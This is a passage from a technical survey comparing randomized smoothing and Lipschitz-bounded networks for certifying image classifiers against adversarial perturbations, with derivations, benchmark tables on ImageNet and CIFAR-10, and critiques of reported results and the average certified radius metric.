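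Denoised smoothing can be applied to a classifier after training, but the whole system is not post-hoc because someone has to train the denoiser. Diffusion denoising comes closest to being fully post-hoc, since both models existed before anyone thought of certifying them. It needs a good diffusion model for the type of image being classified. The ImageNet diffusion model is larger than the classifier, and developers might have to train their own for medical scans or radar images.

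Even there, the certificate covers only the smoothed system, as Salman and colleagues say of their own method. That system can be much less accurate than the original classifier. Carlini and colleagues' vision transformer classifies 97.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly by itself and 88.1% as part of the smoothed system at σ = 0.25. For BEiT on ImageNet, accuracy falls from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. An organisation that has tested and approved a classifier would have to test the smoothed version too.

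Leaving the classifier unchanged also lowers certified accuracy, by an amount that depends on the classifier. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points for Carlini and colleagues' large vision transformer and by nearly 18 points for the much smaller ResNet-110 that Hedayatnia and colleagues used.

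## Smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint, and methods that combine the two

A base classifier's output can jump between classes for neighbouring images. Averaging over Gaussian noise removes these jumps, and the noise level limits how fast the resulting probabilities can change. Smoothing therefore also produces a function with a known Lipschitz constant, and its certified radius is a margin divided by a multiple of that constant.

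### The 1/σ lemma

Let h be any function of the picture with values between 0 and 1. For example, h could be 1 where the base classifier answers "cat" and 0 elsewhere. Let p(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over the noise ε. Salman, Yang and colleagues, in their work on SmoothAdv, and Levine, Singla and Feizi showed that

Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz in l2,

whatever h is. A short proof follows from two steps that Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use for a more general result.

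The first step is Stein's lemma, which gives the gradient of a smoothed function without differentiating h:

∇p(x) = E[ε h(x + ε)] / σ².

If Z is the noise in a given direction, measured in standard deviations, the slope of p in that direction is E[Z h]/σ.

The second step is to find the h that makes this slope as large as possible while keeping the average of h at p. That h equals 1 where Z is above −Φ⁻¹(p) and 0 elsewhere, which is the same half-space that was the worst case in the Neyman-Pearson proof. For this h, E[Z h] equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the bell curve, so the slope of p is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two gives a bound of 1/σ on the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) with respect to the input.

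A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most ‖δ‖/σ each. Class A therefore remains more probable than class B as long as 2‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives Cohen and colleagues' radius, ‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters because the maximum slope of p varies with the vote, from 0.4/σ at 50% to 0.027/σ at 99%. For the cat picture with σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, assuming the steepest slope throughout would reduce the radius from 1.16 to 0.61.

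### What the two families share and where they differ

Let G_k = σΦ⁻¹(p_k) be the transformed score of class k. By the lemma, each G_k is 1-Lipschitz, and the smoothing radius is half the margin between the top two scores. If a Lipschitz-bounded network has L = 1, its certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Smoothing divides by 2 because the lemma bounds the Lipschitz constant of each score separately, whereas the constraint on the network's weights bounds that of the score vector as a whole.

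With two classes, Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing both construct a 1-Lipschitz function that is zero on the decision boundary, so its absolute value at an image can't exceed the image's distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score changes at exactly the maximum rate this constraint allows, so the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives a signed distance classifier.

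| | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What imposes the bound | The weights and activations | Averaging over noise |
| What the bound applies to | The list of class scores | Each transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) |
| Lipschitz constant | Usually 1 | 1/σ |
| Requirement on the network | A known bound on every layer | None |
| How to obtain the value at a picture | One pass through the network | Estimation from many noisy copies |

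The last row is the reason for the different guarantees, since the 1/σ lemma itself is as exact as a bound on the weights.

The two constraints can also apply together. In the lemma's worst case, h jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary, which a network with a bounded slope cannot do. Knowing the base network's Lipschitz constant should therefore give a better bound than either constraint alone.

### Using the base network's own constant

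Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, worked out this combined bound. They average the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes, and assume that each probability is L-Lipschitz in the picture, with L known. The worst case is then a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L. The slope of the smoothed probability is L times the share of the noise that lands on the ramp, which is largest when the ramp is centred on the picture. This gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

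L · erf(1/(2√2·Lσ)),

where erf is the error function, here the probability that the noise in one direction stays within 1/(2L) of zero.

This is smaller than both L, the bound without smoothing, and 0.4/σ, the bound from smoothing alone. The improvement is largest when those two bounds are equal, at σ = 0.4/L. The constant is then 0.79L, and the radius is about 27% larger than either bound alone would give for the same margin. With much stronger or weaker noise, the constant is nearly equal to the smaller of the two bounds.

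They tested this on CIFAR-10 using a network with L = 5 and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Bound used | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's constant, without smoothing | 40.0% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| Smoothing alone | 47.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% |
| Both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 21.9% |

The middle row uses the margin between averaged outputs instead of Cohen and colleagues' radius, so it doesn't represent standard smoothing. The improvement at 0.25 is also larger than the formula allows. If the combined bound enlarges every radius by 27%, any picture it certifies at 0.25 must have a radius of at least 0.197 under smoothing alone. But smoothing alone certified only 32.0% of pictures at 0.19, so something besides the bound must have differed between the two runs. The combined method also loses the speed that is the main convenience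 of a Lipschitz-bounded network, as the time per picture rose from 0.004 to 0.9 seconds.

### Reducing the sampling error

The second part of the 2023 method does not require a known Lipschitz constant. The 1/σ lemma holds for any function h with values between 0 and 1, so it covers averaged probabilities as well as votes. The averaged probabilities can be easier to estimate. Suppose there are two classes and the network's probability for "cat" varies between 0.45 and 0.55 across noisy copies. The vote then flips between 0 and 1, with a variance of about 0.25, while the variance of the probability is at most 0.0025.

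To benefit from this, Delattre and colleagues replace the Clopper-Pearson bound with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits the error of an average of n values to

√(2S log(2/α)/n) + 7 log(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the variance of the sample. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.021 for the wavering vote and less than 0.004 for the probability. A smoother network helps here too, because the variance of an L-Lipschitz function under the noise is at most σ²L².

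Averaging probabilities also has a disadvantage. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on every copy, "cat" gets every vote, but its average is only 0.7. Delattre and colleagues therefore try three ways of turning scores into probabilities, at 50 temperatures each, on a small first sample. They keep the combination that gives the largest radius and estimate its average probabilities from fresh copies.

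They applied this to Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoising. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose by 0.3 points at radius 0.5 and 2.3 points at 1.0, and didn't change at 1.5. They got these gains without a Lipschitz bound on the base network.

The certificate holds for a smoothed classifier with one fixed conversion from scores to probabilities. The procedure, however, chooses the conversion separately for each picture, so an attacked picture may get a different conversion and therefore a different classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover. The same problem arises when a system chooses σ for each picture. Choosing one conversion in advance for all pictures would avoid the problem but might reduce the gain.

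### A larger radius and a tighter interval

The 2025 paper by Delattre and colleagues applies the ramp argument to Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p. It again assumes that the base network's class probability is L-Lipschitz. Position the ramp so that its average over the noise equals p. The slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is then at most

L · P(the noise lands on the ramp) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

For two classes, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p_A) divided by the largest value of this expression near the image. As L grows, the ramp steepens into a half-space and the expression approaches 1/σ. With the paper's illustrative values of L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the expression equals 7.0 at an even vote instead of 1/σ ≈ 8.3, which makes the radius about 18% larger. The advantage shrinks as the vote approaches 100%.

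A certificate needs a useful proven upper limit on L, which ordinary networks lack. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, the product of the layers' constants is about 10 billion, so the larger radius is indistinguishable from the standard one. Delattre and colleagues searched near the test pictures by gradient ascent and found a constant of 19, but a search gives only a lower limit on the true constant. They also searched only within 0.15 of each picture, while a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12 has a length of 6.7.

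They therefore describe this certified accuracy as an approximation that helps to explain the gap between certificates and attacks. It is closer to the network's accuracy under PGD than the standard certified accuracy is. For Hu and colleagues' bounded network with linear residual blocks, the product of the constants is 6 and the search found 4.8. Using 6 would give a valid certificate, but at σ = 0.12 and with a nearly even vote, it would be only about 8% larger than the standard one.

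The second contribution of Delattre and colleagues, a tighter confidence interval, needs no assumption about L. CERTIFY does not use the runner-up's share, so it abstains unless one class has a majority. The standard way to bound several shares at once is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of classes. For ImageNet, each bound then has a failure probability of one in a million. Some earlier work divided α by two instead, but Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample to that shortcut.

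The class partitioning method first draws 100 copies and sorts the classes into groups. The leader and the runner-up each get their own group, and the remaining classes share one. While the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves its largest class into a separate group. It then draws fresh copies and divides α by the number of groups, which is typically three to five. An upper bound on the shared group's total is also an upper bound on every class in it.

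Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, and 45% of the labels are "cat", 30% are "dog" and 25% are other classes. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, CERTIFY abstains, the full Bonferroni correction certifies a radius of about 0.07, and the grouping method with three groups certifies about 0.08. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the grouping method roughly matched the better of the two older procedures, which was CERTIFY's interval at low noise and the full correction at high noise. The improvement was slightly larger on ImageNet, which has more classes.

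### Randomness inside a bounded network

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines the families in the opposite order. Its method, HyCAS, starts with a network whose layers have bounded norms and adds random operations inside it. Three parallel streams replace each convolution: a norm-limited convolution, a randomly drawn filter, and a filter that removes high frequencies. Each stream multiplies its output by a random mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result back to the output. This can at most double a change in the output, so a 1-Lipschitz stream becomes 2-Lipschitz.

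HyCAS averages the scores over this internal randomness. An average of 2-Lipschitz functions is also 2-Lipschitz, so if the bound of 2 holds for the whole network, the certified radius is

M/4,

where M is the margin between the top two averaged scores. This is cautious, because the usual formula M/(L√2) would give M/2.83. The certificate still has a chance of error, since HyCAS estimates the averages by sampling.

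Ten blocks with a constant of 2 each could have a combined constant of 1,024, so the design of the blocks alone does not guarantee the bound of 2. Dhar and colleagues restore the bound by scaling down the last layer, which reduces every margin by the same factor. Their proof requires masks that do not depend on the features they multiply, but their appendix computes the masks from attention maps of those same features. If a mask m(x) rises with x, the product x·m(x) can change faster than x, so the bound fails as stated.

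HyCAS computes both a margin certificate and an ordinary smoothing certificate, and returns the larger. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 0.95, so HyCAS's certified accuracy of 8.5% at radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10 must come from the margin certificate.

At radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10, HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 44.3%, compared with 39.1% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, the figures are 32.7% and 30.6%. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, plain smoothing certified 32.4% at radius 0.75, and adding the norm-limited convolutions raised this to 36.9%. The other two streams and the final random masks account for the rest of the gain. One pass through a ResNet-50 takes 68.3 milliseconds with HyCAS and 4.6 without it.

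The comparison is also hard to trust. It lists two older Lipschitz-bounded networks at about 70% clean accuracy on ImageNet, whereas a LipNeXt with a billion parameters reached only 51.7% on an easier version with 400 classes. This and the problem with the masks make the reported gains weak evidence that internal randomness enlarges certificates.

### A margin test for a trained classifier

Smoothing adds a probabilistic guarantee after training. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to add a deterministic one. They leave the classifier unchanged and use a detector that withholds the classifier's answer on suspicious images, instead of guaranteeing that the answer is stable.

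Suppose an attacker moves a picture x by at most ε to z and thereby changes its class from "cat" to "dog". The lead of "cat" over "dog" is at least M(x) before the attack and at most −M(z) after it. If the scores are L-Lipschitz, this lead can fall by no more than √2·Lε, so

M(x) + M(z) ≤ √2·Lε.

The defender sees only z, but M(x) cannot be negative, so M(z) is at most √2·Lε. A detector that rejects every picture with a margin at or below this limit catches every successful attack of size ε or less. In effect, it abstains when the certified radius is too small, as GloRo does with its extra class.

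Such a detector also rejects clean images with small margins. On SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, the detector rejected 31.5% of clean images at ε = 0.3 and 95% at ε = 1.0. Zhang and colleagues report that a rule based on SortNet's own certified radius rejected 59% at ε = 0.3. The two rules would be identical if they used the same Lipschitz constant and divisor, so the new lemma cannot explain the difference.

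For an ordinary pretrained classifier L is unknown, and the detector estimates it from the picture it receives. It runs a short attack on z and finds a nearby picture z′, at most ε away, on which the lead of z's class is q′. This lead is negative if the attack changed the class. The estimate is

L′ = (M(z) − q′)/(√2ε).

The detector then rejects z if M(z) + q′ ≤ √2·L′ε. Substituting L′ reduces this test to q′ ≤ 0, so the detector rejects a picture exactly when the defender's own attack on it succeeds. The test is sensible because an adversarial example always has a picture of another class within ε, namely the original, but a ten-step search can miss it. A second version of the detector also searches for a nearby point with a large margin and uses it in its estimate, but this version still depends on a local search.

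Zhang and colleagues count a rejection as certified if L′ is at least as large as the constant that the pair x and z requires. For the simpler detector, this means z′ lies at least as deep inside another class as x did inside its own. Checking this requires the original picture, which a deployed system does not have. The certified share is therefore a statistic about test attacks, and the user of a pretrained classifier gets no guarantee for a picture the detector accepts.

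On a standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.1, the simpler detector rejected every successful attack in the main test, and 76% of these rejections met the condition. It also rejected 29.5% of clean images. At ε = 0.5, it rejected 92.7% of clean images, but adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 29.8%.

When attackers who knew about the detector maximised the margin of the wrong class, the certified share fell to between 3% and 33% across both versions and both datasets. The detectors still rejected all of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 87% to 99.6% of them on ImageNet. When the defender searched more thoroughly, the certified share rose to between 67.5% and 99.5%, but computing it still requires the original images.

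## Certified accuracy at matched radii

Papers on the two families rarely use the same radii. Those on Lipschitz-bounded networks report certified accuracy at 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, while those on smoothing use multiples of 0.25 or 0.5. The main exception is radius 1.0 on ImageNet, which Hu and colleagues included in their tests of LipNeXt because smoothing papers use it.

Results at different radii are partly comparable, because a classifier's certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Any image certified at radius 0.5 is also certified at 0.42, so a classifier with 65% certified accuracy at 0.5 has at least 65% at 0.42.

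### ImageNet

The table lists each classifier's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and its clean accuracy. LiResNet is the 2023 network with linear residual blocks. Its figures come from the LipNeXt paper, which uses LiResNet as a baseline.

| Classifier | Family | Pre-trained classifier? | Clean accuracy | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | Lipschitz | No | 18.8% | 14.2% |
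| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Lipschitz | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | Smoothing | No | 57% | 37% |
| Ensemble of networks trained on noise | Smoothing | No | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | Smoothing | Yes | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned on the worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | Smoothing | Yes | 79% | 64% |

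Smoothing leads Lipschitz-bounded networks by a wide margin. Diffusion denoising certifies 2.4 times as many images as LipNeXt, and even the plain smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 beats LipNeXt by almost 15 percentage points. The highest figure for smoothing at this radius appears to be the 64% that Hedayatnia and colleagues reported in 2025, though they measured it on only 100 images. LipNeXt, from January 2026, appears to hold the record for Lipschitz-bounded networks, as the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues discusses no later record.

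At radius 0.14, a version of LipNeXt trained for small perturbations certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. Smoothing papers seldom report this radius, but their other results show that smoothing certifies more. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5, so the same classifier certifies at least 49% at 0.14. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.1% at 0.14 for ordinary smoothing of a ResNet-50, with 2,000 noisy copies per image. For diffusion denoising with σ = 0.25, the figure must lie between the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues certified at 0.5 and the clean accuracy of 82.8%. Its lead over LipNeXt is therefore at least 29.9 points at 0.14, compared with 31.9 points at 1.0.

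### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the two families are much closer. Each row below describes a single classifier, and the smoothed ones all use σ = 0.25. MACER, which trains a network to maximise its certified radius, represents smoothing without a diffusion model. A dash means the comparison has no figure at that radius.

| Classifier | Extra data | Clean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
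| AOL, 136 million parameters | None | 71.6% | 64.0% | – | 56.4% | 49.0% | – |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | None | 81.5% | 71.2% | – | 59.2% | 45.9% | – |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | None | 85.0% | 73.2% | – | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| Smoothing, MACER | None | 81.0% | – | 71.0% | – | – | 59.0% |
| Smoothing, diffusion and fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | None | 85.9% | – | 76.7% | – | – | 63.8% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Generated pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% | – | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
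| Smoothing, diffusion and fine-tuned vision transformer | Pre-training | 91.2% | – | 79.3% | – | – | 65.5% |

Without extra data, smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy at all three radii used for the Lipschitz-bounded networks. The smoothed Wide-ResNet certifies 76.7% at 0.25, more than any Lipschitz-bounded network trained without extra data certifies at 0.14. It certifies 63.8% at 0.5, so it must certify at least that much at 0.28 and 0.42, where the best of those networks reach 59.2% and 49.0%.

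With extra data, LipNeXt has the higher clean accuracy, and the order at small radii is less obvious. The next table gives the lowest certified accuracy that each smoothed classifier could have at the Lipschitz radii, along with a linear interpolation between the two nearest published figures. The published curves steepen as the radius grows, so the interpolated estimates at 0.14 are probably slightly too low.

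| Radius | LipNeXt with generated pictures | Smoothed transformer: minimum | Estimate | Smoothed Wide-ResNet: minimum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 81.7% | 79.3% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| 0.28 | 68.6% | 65.5% | 77.5% | 63.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.42 | 55.8% | 65.5% | 69.7% | 63.8% | 67.7% |

At a radius of 0.42, smoothing is certainly ahead of LipNeXt, by at least 8 points with the Wide-ResNet and nearly 10 with the transformer. At 0.28 it is very probably ahead. At 0.14 the transformer is estimated to lead by about 3 points, and the Wide-ResNet is roughly level with LipNeXt.

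The comparison with the Wide-ResNet is arguably fairer, because both systems use a diffusion model (LipNeXt for extra training images, smoothing to remove noise) and neither uses a classifier pre-trained on a larger dataset. In this comparison, the best Lipschitz-bounded network matches smoothing's certified accuracy at the smallest standard radius, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is about seven percentage points higher.

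Few methods match randomised smoothing at radii larger than the standard Lipschitz ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 54.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. An ensemble of networks trained on noise had already reached 52.4% at 0.75 in 2022. The two-point difference could be chance, given only 500 images. HyCAS, a 2026 hybrid that adds randomness inside a Lipschitz-bounded network, reached 44.3% at 0.75.

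### LipNeXt and the networks before it

The next table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the strongest earlier Lipschitz-bounded network on most of these tests. All results are from Hu and colleagues. The networks in rows marked "generated" also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
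| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet, 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet, 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
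| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt, 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet, 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet, 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

LipNeXt improves most on Tiny-ImageNet, by about six points at every radius. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, a BRONet with less than a seventh as many parameters comes within 1.3 points of LipNeXt at the two larger radii. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet trained with generated images, although its clean accuracy is nearly five points higher.

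Two results for the largest CIFAR models look unusual. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points but certified accuracy at radius 0.28 by only 0.6. On CIFAR-100, the same doubling raised certified accuracy by 4.0 points at 0.14 and 0.7 at 0.28. The paper does not explain these jumps. The near-tie with smoothing at 0.14 depends on the larger CIFAR-10 model, since the 256-million-parameter version certifies 79.2% at that radius.

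AOL still has higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at a radius of 0.42 on CIFAR-10 without generated training images, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is 10 to 13 percentage points lower. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layer designs because, they argue, the best choice depends on the target radius, the architecture, and the available memory and computation.

### Choosing a different model for each radius

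Smoothing papers usually report the best noise level for each radius, and Hu and colleagues do something similar on ImageNet. They trained a separate LipNeXt model for each of the two test radii, setting the largest radius in training to 1.5 times the test radius. The model trained for radius 1.0 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for 0.14. They don't report either model's certified accuracy at the other's radius.

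This choice doesn't explain smoothing's lead on ImageNet. Diffusion denoising with a single noise level, σ = 0.5, certifies 67.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, so one classifier beats both LipNeXt models, each at the radius it was trained for. Dual Randomized Smoothing, which chooses the noise level for each image within one certified system, also certifies 48.0% at 1.0 in tests by Sun and colleagues.

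On CIFAR-10, all the smoothing figures in the main table use one noise level, so they need no correction. In the comparison without extra data, smoothing leads even though the choice of model favours the Lipschitz side, whose best results at radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 come from three different networks.

### Small test sets and repeated measurements

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing takes so much computation that most papers certify at most 1,000 pictures. Cohen and colleagues used 500 from ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues 1,000, and Hedayatnia and colleagues 100. If the pictures are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the 37% result, 3 for the 54.3% result, and 9 for the 64% result. The first two margins are far too small to reverse the order at radius 1.0. The third leaves doubt about how much Hedayatnia and colleagues' fine-tuning adds, because the rise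 from 59% to 64% amounts to five pictures.

The main CIFAR-10 results for diffusion denoising don't have this problem, because Carlini and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images. Their margin of error is about one percentage point.

Later papers often repeat an earlier method with different components, and the new result is then cited under the original method's name. Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 with an unchanged vision transformer. Hedayatnia and colleagues list the method at 45.2% because they replaced the transformer with a ResNet-110 to compare training methods on equal terms. That was reasonable for their purpose, but using their baseline to compare smoothing with other families would understate its certified accuracy by about 18 points. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, Sun and colleagues repeated the method and got 52.4% instead of 54.3%, a difference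 within sampling error.

Carlini and colleagues put smoothing at a small disadvantage by drawing 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image instead of the usual 100,000, which shortens every certified radius slightly. The allowance for sampling error also lowers smoothing's certified accuracy, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network needs no such allowance.

### Pre-training, generated pictures and model size

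The clearest unfairness in the ImageNet table is that the diffusion-denoising results use a classifier pre-trained on a larger dataset, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. The ensemble trained on noise used neither a pre-trained classifier nor a diffusion model, and it still certified 44.6% at radius 1.0. That is about 22 points above LipNeXt, compared with a lead of 32 points for diffusion denoising.

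Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 give a rough upper limit on how much pre-training helps on that dataset. The table compares their two classifiers after fine-tuning on denoised images.

| | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 only | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

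At radius 1.0 both use σ = 0.5, with clean accuracies of 74.5% and 81.5%. The transformer architecture and its pre-training together add 5.3 points of clean accuracy but at most 2.6 points of certified accuracy, and none at the larger radii. Before fine-tuning, the transformer's advantage at a radius of 0.5 was 7.3 points, so a little fine-tuning evidently has much the same effect as pre-training.

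Pre-training is a flaw in the comparison, but the ability to use it is also one of smoothing's advantages. A developer can put a diffusion model in front of any strong classifier, but cannot load the same classifier's weights into a 1-Lipschitz network without breaking the bound. A Lipschitz-bounded network would need its own pre-training. Hu and colleagues name training on large collections of captioned images as the next step for LipNeXt, so nobody yet knows how much this would add.

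Training on generated images could narrow the ImageNet gap somewhat, since LipNeXt's ImageNet results don't use them. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 by 3.1 points. A similar gain would still leave LipNeXt below the 49% that Cohen and colleagues certified at a radius more than three times as large.

The Lipschitz side, by contrast, has the advantage of larger models. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has two billion parameters, against 857 million for the diffusion model and classifier together and about 26 million for a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it has 512 million, against 137 million for the diffusion model with the transformer and 86 million with the Wide-ResNet. Parameter counts are a poor guide to computing time, because smoothing runs its networks thousands of times for each certificate.

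### What explains the gap

On ImageNet, much of LipNeXt's deficit is already present in its clean accuracy. At radius 1.0 it certifies 55% of the images it classifies correctly, while diffusion denoising certifies 70%. With the clean accuracy of diffusion denoising and its own 55% share, LipNeXt would certify about 42% of all images. Raising the share to 70% at its own clean accuracy would bring it to only 29%. The two quantities aren't independent, since training for a large radius lowers clean accuracy, but the calculation suggests that recognising a thousand classes is harder for LipNeXt than certifying the images it classifies correctly.

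On CIFAR-10 the pattern is reversed, and LipNeXt's weakness is its margins. With generated images, it classifies slightly more unperturbed images correctly than the smoothed transformer and falls behind only as the radius grows. It certifies 60% of its correctly classified images at a radius of 0.42, while the smoothed transformer certifies 72% of its own at the larger radius of 0.5.

Part of that shortfall may come from loose certificates rather than real vulnerability. In Lai and colleagues' attacks on BRONet, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy grew from 6 points at radius 0.14 to 22 at 0.42, and smoothing's lead also grows with the radius. But smoothing's certificates are conservative too, and nobody has run the same attacks on both systems, so comparing certificates doesn't show which classifier is harder to fool.

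Cohen and colleagues suggested that smoothing succeeds because it allows larger networks and leaves the base classifier free to express more complicated functions. They compared it with a deterministic method by Wong and colleagues, which trains a network for robustness and certifies it by solving a relaxed optimisation problem. On CIFAR-10, smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii with the same small residual network, and at every radius with a 110-layer network. They attributed the deterministic method's weaker results to its training, which, according to Wong and colleagues, regularises networks so strongly that many of their weights become zero.

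Unlike most comparisons, that experiment separates the effect of the architecture from that of the certification method. But its deterministic method is not a modern Lipschitz-bounded network, and the explanation fits current networks less well. Orthogonal layers preserve length instead of shrinking towards zero, and LipNeXt is far larger than the ResNet-50 that outperforms it. The ImageNet results therefore rule out a simple lack of parameters as the cause. They also show that smoothing can lead without attention layers, since a ResNet-50 has none.

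The Lipschitz constraint alone cannot explain why LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 22.4%, because a smoothed classifier obeys one too. Its transformed scores σΦ⁻¹(p_k) are each 1-Lipschitz, and diffusion denoising, apart from sampling error, uses such scores to certify more than half of a sample of ImageNet images at radius 1.0.

That leaves the requirement that every layer obey the bound, which restricts the functions a network of a given size can compute and makes it harder to train. Randomised smoothing averages the outputs of a large unconstrained network, and a bounded network might have to be enormous to reproduce those averages in one pass. LipNeXt's steady improvement with width is consistent with this. On the full ImageNet, however, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 1.3 points, from 21.1% to 22.4%. At that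 rate, it would take about eleven more doublings to reach the 37% reported in 2019, so greater size alone is unlikely to close the gap.

The quality of the base classifier explains more of smoothing's lead on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. With plain noise training, Cohen and colleagues' method certified 61% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 43% at 0.5, according to results collected by Carlini and colleagues. This is roughly level with LipNeXt trained without generated images, which certifies 59% at 0.28 and 46% at 0.42. Smoothing gained its clear lead on CIFAR-10 later, through better training methods and diffusion models, whereas plain noise training was already enough for a lead on ImageNet.

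### Average certified radius as a summary score

Some papers on smoothing avoid choosing a radius by reporting the average certified radius (ACR). This is the sum of the certified radii of all correctly classified test pictures, divided by the number of test pictures, so a misclassified picture counts as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using it. (They include all three authors of Dual Randomized Smoothing.)

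A survey covered 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these papers adapted the base classifier and claimed the best results. Seven of the ten based that claim on average certified radius (ACR) alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Their first objection is that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. Suppose half the test pictures are cats and half are dogs, and a classifier always answers "cat". Every noisy copy gets the same answer, so the certified radius is the largest that the number of copies allows. Compare it with a classifier that gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every picture. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the two have these scores:

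| Noisy copies per picture | Always "cat" | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

Sun and colleagues give the first three rows, and the last follows from the same formula. The order of the two classifiers changes twice as the sample grows, although neither classifier has changed. The useless classifier always ranks higher beyond 200 copies.

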